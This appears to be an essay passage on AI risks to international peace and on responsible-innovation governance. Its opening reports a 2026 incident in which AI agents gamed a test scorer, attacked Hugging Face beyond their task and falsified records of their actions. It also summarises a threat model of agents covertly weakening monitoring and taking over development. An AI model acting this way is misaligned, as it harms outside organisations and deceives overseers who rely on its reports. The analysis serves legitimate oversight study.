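The trouble usually started with agents whose exercises were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They looked for ways to cheat and within hours had a method for producing the right answers. They then wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly a search for clues about that scorer. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined in. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined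 contained falsified records of the agents' actions.

The investigation had serious limits. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and METR describes those tools as often unreliable. The investigators couldn't query the model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not intended for release. OpenAI also set the dates and could redact non-public information. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, which didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

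Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to calling such work independent. One also noted that the investigators had analysed the incident with a model that took part in it. These are good reasons to be careful in drawing conclusions about the agents' motives and about what happened outside the dates OpenAI set. They cast little doubt on the attack itself, which OpenAI acknowledges.

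### Loss of control or misuse first

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, makes the strongest case that loss of control is no longer hypothetical. She was one of the three investigators but writes in a personal capacity. In July, more than a thousand agents worked on joint projects for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file.

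Cotra thinks that within about six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. It could weaken the company's monitoring, draw in newer models and gradually take over developing their successors. By the time anyone noticed, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems. She places the July incident more than halfway from the earlier cheating to a takeover.

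That last estimate is a personal judgement, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. Her point about warning signs is more persuasive. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. If later agents hide better, a policy of dealing with established risks first could mean waiting for evidence that never appears. The July incident was also not the only one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

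One argument for putting misuse first is that the agents were trying to get a passing score. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as METR's report, says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The setting was also unusual, because the agents were told to hack and many were given exercises they couldn't complete. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, although the intrusion into OpenAI's systems went on for longer. By contrast, the Russian-speaking group that used Claude targeted ministries, embassies and drone suppliers during a war. For an office concerned with relations between states, that is already the more serious kind of harm.

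The July attack is also evidence about misuse. Agents that can break into a company to improve a test score could do the same for an intelligence service or a criminal gang. If open-weight models stay only months behind the leading ones, many more people will soon have agents with similar abilities.

Ovink's ordering is still defensible if risks are ranked by their present harm to peace and security. But his 2023 reason for it, that the alternative was hypothetical, now needs qualifying. An AI that humans can't bring back under control is still speculative, but agents have attacked an outside organisation without anyone's instruction and without their developer's knowledge. The SIPRI report ties loss of control to superintelligence, so it doesn't obviously cover such an incident, which didn't require superintelligence.

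How to rank the two risks depends largely on whether the harm done so far matters more than the chance of missing the last clear warning. The risks also overlap, because poor control makes misuse harder to prevent. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, point out that biosecurity guardrails are hard to build when nobody knows how some AI systems will act. But the remedies differ more than Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink acknowledge. Checking customers can stop a spy from using a model, but it does nothing about AI agents in the developer's own laboratory, where there is no customer to check.

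## What AI practitioners are asked to do and what they cannot do alone

Ovink looks first to the people who build AI to carry out such checks. He and Boulanin call them the "first line of defence". When UNODA launched the project's handbook, it also described practitioners as well placed to reduce the risks, but acknowledged that they can find it hard to foresee how their work might cause harm.

That concession weakens the claim that practitioners are the best judges of misuse. An engineer knows what a model can do, but not necessarily what a militia wants or can afford. Practitioners are "first" mainly because they make decisions before anyone outside the laboratory can, and they often need outside help to make those decisions well.

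### From identifying a risk to acting on it

Responsible innovation is supposed to organise that help. As the SIPRI report describes it, practitioners identify the risks and benefits of their work, evaluate how likely and large they are, and use the results to guide or limit what they build. The method has no fixed rules, so it can fit any AI system, but it can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

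Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer (2025), in *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security*, set out to give practitioners the basic knowledge and means to do this, and cover decisions about releasing work as well as developing it. The project's teaching slides, UNODA's *Responsible AI for Peace and Security* (2025), present a framework with three steps:

1. Map the risk by asking what could go wrong, for example through red-teaming, in which people probe a system as an attacker would.
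2. Decide whether to accept the risk, mitigate it, avoid it by stopping the work, or transfer it.
3. Work out what a researcher or engineer can do personally, and what to pass on and to whom.

"Transfer" here means telling colleagues, an institution or the government about the risk. This alerts someone with more power, but the risk remains until that person acts.

Righetti and Boulanin (2026) apply much the same process to robotics in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* Ovink commented on a draft but is not an author. Their questions help with an example that the SIPRI report mentions only briefly, a new algorithm for controlling a swarm of drones. Suppose a university group has written software that lets dozens of small drones search a disaster area together, and wants to share the code publicly on GitHub, a software-sharing site.

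The group would first ask who might misuse the code and how easily. Righetti and Boulanin think swarming offers malicious actors more than surgical robotics does, and that a mature software package is easier to misuse than a theoretical paper. One precedent is Betaflight, an open-source flight control program that Ukrainian drone makers already use to build attack drones. The group would also ask whom an attack would hurt, whether it would be a single local event or repeated on a large scale, and whether the harm would be direct.

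The group could evaluate the answers by scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplying the two scores. Tested, well-documented code might get 2 for likelihood and 3 for severity, for a total of 6, a high risk. A paper that explained the mathematics without the code might get 1 for likelihood and the same severity, for a total of 3.

The example chart that Righetti and Boulanin provide labels a score of 3 as medium in the grid but low in the key, where a project may need no action. This inconsistency matters because many threats to international peace are unlikely but severe, and could receive that score. Multiplying likelihood by severity also gives an improbable massacre the same score as a near-certain but minor harm. UNODA is stricter and writes in its slides that a risk to peace and security is unlikely to be simply accepted.

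The group would then weigh the risk against the benefits, such as faster rescues and progress for other laboratories. Righetti and Boulanin admit that this judgment is partly subjective and recommend including people with different views. For example, a rescue service might well want the code published, while people living near a militia might not.

### Choosing how to release the work

Both the SIPRI report and Righetti and Boulanin reject a simple choice between open and closed research. They list many intermediate measures, which would suit the swarm software to different degrees:

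| Measure | What the group could do | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding details | Publish the method and results without code that is ready to fly | Other researchers can't easily reproduce the work |
| Limited functions | Release a version that works only in simulation | A skilled user may be able to adapt it to real drones |
| Staged access | Release the parts gradually and watch for misuse | The group may never learn what people do with their copies |
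| Customer checks | Give the code only to identified researchers who accept terms of use | Someone has to do the checking, and unknown researchers may lose out |
| Geofencing | Program the drones not to enter certain areas | A user can delete the restriction from open code |
| Usage monitoring | Record how people use the software | It works only if the group keeps some connection to the software |

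The last two measures suit companies better than universities. Boston Dynamics has developed ways to detect when someone has armed one of its robot dogs. A university group that has posted its code has no such control, so its most important decision comes before publication. For the swarm software, the group could reasonably publish the paper and a simulation, and share the flight code with laboratories it can identify.

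Safeguards have drawbacks even for companies with full control. Filters that stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers often block harmless ones too, according to the SIPRI report, and they can slow the system down because a second AI has to check the first. Companies told Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink that they had detected or quickly stopped many forms of misuse but couldn't foresee every form. OpenAI had tested whether early language models would help with malicious software and misleading political content, then found people using them to advertise dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies.

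Righetti and Boulanin suggest robotics could go further and screen high-risk papers before publication, as the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv do for biology and medicine. They also propose that people identify themselves and state their purpose before downloading certain code, a practice they say is already common among companies that make synthetic genes. In the ORF essay *AI risks for international peace and security*, Ovink likewise argues that AI can borrow from fields with longer experience of dual-use technology. Righetti and Boulanin acknowledge that laboratories, companies or governments could use such controls as an excuse to close off research.

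### Teaching future practitioners

Few universities prepare students for these decisions. The SIPRI report names New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn among the exceptions. In July 2024, Boulanin and several co-authors called in *IEEE Spectrum* for more training for AI developers.

The main proposal is to teach the subject in technical courses, because students tend to see a separate ethics class as unrelated to engineering. A lecturer teaching robot design could ask how someone might misuse the robot and what design change would make that harder. The UNODA slides include a similar exercise, in which groups of four or five students spend 15 minutes finding examples of how AI could undermine peace and security. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink also want students to work with lawyers and social scientists.

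Leonard Günzel, an underwater robotics engineer who writes on the UNODA blog, proposes compulsory ethics seminars at every level, taught by engineers. He studied up to master's level without having to take an ethics course. He cites research by Erin Cech, who found that American engineering students cared less about public welfare as their studies went on. This suggests that something in the training discourages concern, though it doesn't show that a seminar would restore it. Günzel acknowledges that adding seminars would be difficult because the curriculum is already full and employers keep asking for new skills.

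### What stands in the way

Researchers who know all this may still have good reasons to ignore it. Academic careers depend on publishing, and researchers don't get promoted for holding back risky code. Many large universities have review boards that could advise on misuse, but researchers usually have to approach them. Junior researchers in particular often don't, sometimes even when they have a duty to. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink suggest that senior academics set an example and that universities count responsible innovation towards promotion. Righetti and Boulanin add that funders could require a risk assessment and that conferences could give awards for good ones. Awards are easy to introduce, but a funder's requirement would probably do more because it would also apply to researchers who aren't already interested.

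The problem for small companies is a lack of staff. At a roundtable for the SIPRI report, they asked for checklists, self-assessments and basic ways to screen users. Brockmann points out that staff who handle export controls already know how to check customers and assess risky transfers, so companies and universities could connect these staff with their ethics boards. This is sensible advice for an organisation that has both, but a ten-person start-up may have neither. A checklist would help it catch an obviously suspicious buyer, but would be much less useful against someone like the Moscow procurement manager, whose individual requests to Claude all looked ordinary.

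Some engineers say that if they don't build something, someone else will. Günzel began to question this attitude after a colleague joked that their project partner could repaint their yellow research robot military grey and sell it to the armed forces. Günzel replies that engineers remain responsible for the consequences of their work, and that if they share ethical values they can stop or redirect a project, or at least draw attention to it. He cites the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 over its approach to safety and whose departure added to a public debate.

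The objection is partly a claim about facts, so his reply doesn't fully answer it. A group achieves little by withholding its swarm software if equally good software is already public, but it could gain useful time if it is a year ahead. The objection is also weaker against releasing something more safely than against refusing to build it, because a safer release means giving up much less. But where competitors are ready to step in, individual conscience isn't enough, and engineers need a rule that covers the competitors too.

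Companies face the same pressure on a larger scale. According to the SIPRI report, the release of ChatGPT reportedly led Google and Anthropic to bring out their own products faster. Politics can have a similar effect. The US administration that took office in 2025 revoked an executive order on AI safety and criticised some company safeguards as partisan. Companies can drop safeguards they adopted voluntarily, and around the same time Meta and YouTube loosened some of their restrictions.

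Outsiders can't easily tell when this happens, because companies publish few technical details about their tests. Representatives of several large companies told Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink that too much detail would help attackers get around the safeguards, and that they preferred to share the details with other companies and with government AI safety institutes. This concern is legitimate for how a filter works, but much weaker for whether a company ran a test, who checked it and whether the model failed. The SIPRI report recommends giving vetted outsiders access to models without the usal safety restrictions. But the terms of such access can greatly limit what outsiders learn, as in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI set the dates and could redact information.

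### Why companies wait for each other

A simple example shows why the collective action problem led Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink to conclude that self-governance would not be enough. Suppose two companies, A and B, are about to release similar models, and each can either test for three months first or release immediately. The invented numbers below show how well each company does.

| | B tests | B rushes |
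|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by rushing whether B tests (4 instead of 3) or rushes (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both tested.

If a regulator imposes a penalty worth 2 on any company that skips the tests, rushing brings only 2 against a careful rival and 0 against a careless one, so testing is better in either case. Both companies test, neither pays the penalty, and each ends up with 3. Regulation can in this way help companies that would like to be careful. Brockmann gives the example of IBM, which gave up certain sales because of ethical and human rights concerns and asked governments for tighter export controls on AI surveillance products.

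The conclusion depends on the numbers, because rushing might be a bad choice even without a penalty if a disaster would ruin the company responsible. But many of the harms that worry Ovink, such as a faked recording in a foreign election, mostly affect people who are not the company's customers. The penalty also fails if a third company in another country can ignore it, which is why Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink call for international coordination and minimum standards.

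Some still make the 2022 argument that voluntary action can help prevent government restrictions. In January 2026 Righetti and Boulanin urged roboticists to act, partly to head off "potentially counterproductive" regulation, and said their plan called for a change of culture more than for new rules. This differs from the SIPRI report partly because they were addressing roboticists, while the report is mainly for people who work on governance. But Boulanin, at least, continues to use both arguments.

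### The requests to governments and the measures of 2026

The SIPRI report's main recommendations for states are to support education in responsible AI, build independent facilities for testing models, and help companies, especially small ones, put responsible innovation into practice. It recommends that international organisations raise awareness of the risks, coordinate their work and help states compare testing methods. UNODA, for instance, could help form a joint working group across the treaties on chemical, biological, nuclear and certain conventional weapons. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, could help poorer states share testing facilities.

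These requests are modest compared with the problem the report describes. A public testing laboratory would make testing cheaper for company A, but A would still fall three months behind B. Of the measures in the report, only enforceable minimum standards would directly address that disadvantage. The recommendations to states don't say what the standards should require or who would enforce them. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink instead stress that much can begin without a new international agreement, which is realistic given the state of relations between the major powers.

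Not every government wants more restraint. The SIPRI report notes that several European countries became less worried about the use of civilian technology in weapons after seeing Ukraine use it to defend itself. The European Commission has proposed allowing dual-use projects in its next research programme, which starts in 2028. One public body may therefore tell a researcher to manage the risk of military use while another offers funding for dual-use work.

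The existing international guidance is also limited. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink value the G7's code of conduct and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but both are voluntary and give little detail on how to evaluate a model. The OECD's newer guidance on responsible business conduct (2026) is more procedural. It sets out steps for companies to write the checks into their policies, find and reduce harms, and track and report the results.

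The most concrete step of 2026 came from the White House. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

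The accord provides some of the outside scrutiny that the SIPRI report called for. It also helps with the problem of companies A and B, because it commits several direct competitors to the same dates. But a company that breaks a voluntary commitment may face no penalty, and the auditors will start before the minimum standards are due. The six companies are all American, so the accord leaves out the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models. It also does nothing for the small firms and university laboratories that, according to Ovink and his co-authors, need the most help.

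The SIPRI report proposed that the UN's new scientific panel on AI make peace and security a standard item on its agenda. The panel's warning in June 2026 about catastrophic harm, including harm from malicious users, shows that it takes the subject seriously. As a scientific body, however, it can inform governments about the risk but cannot require any company to test a model before release.
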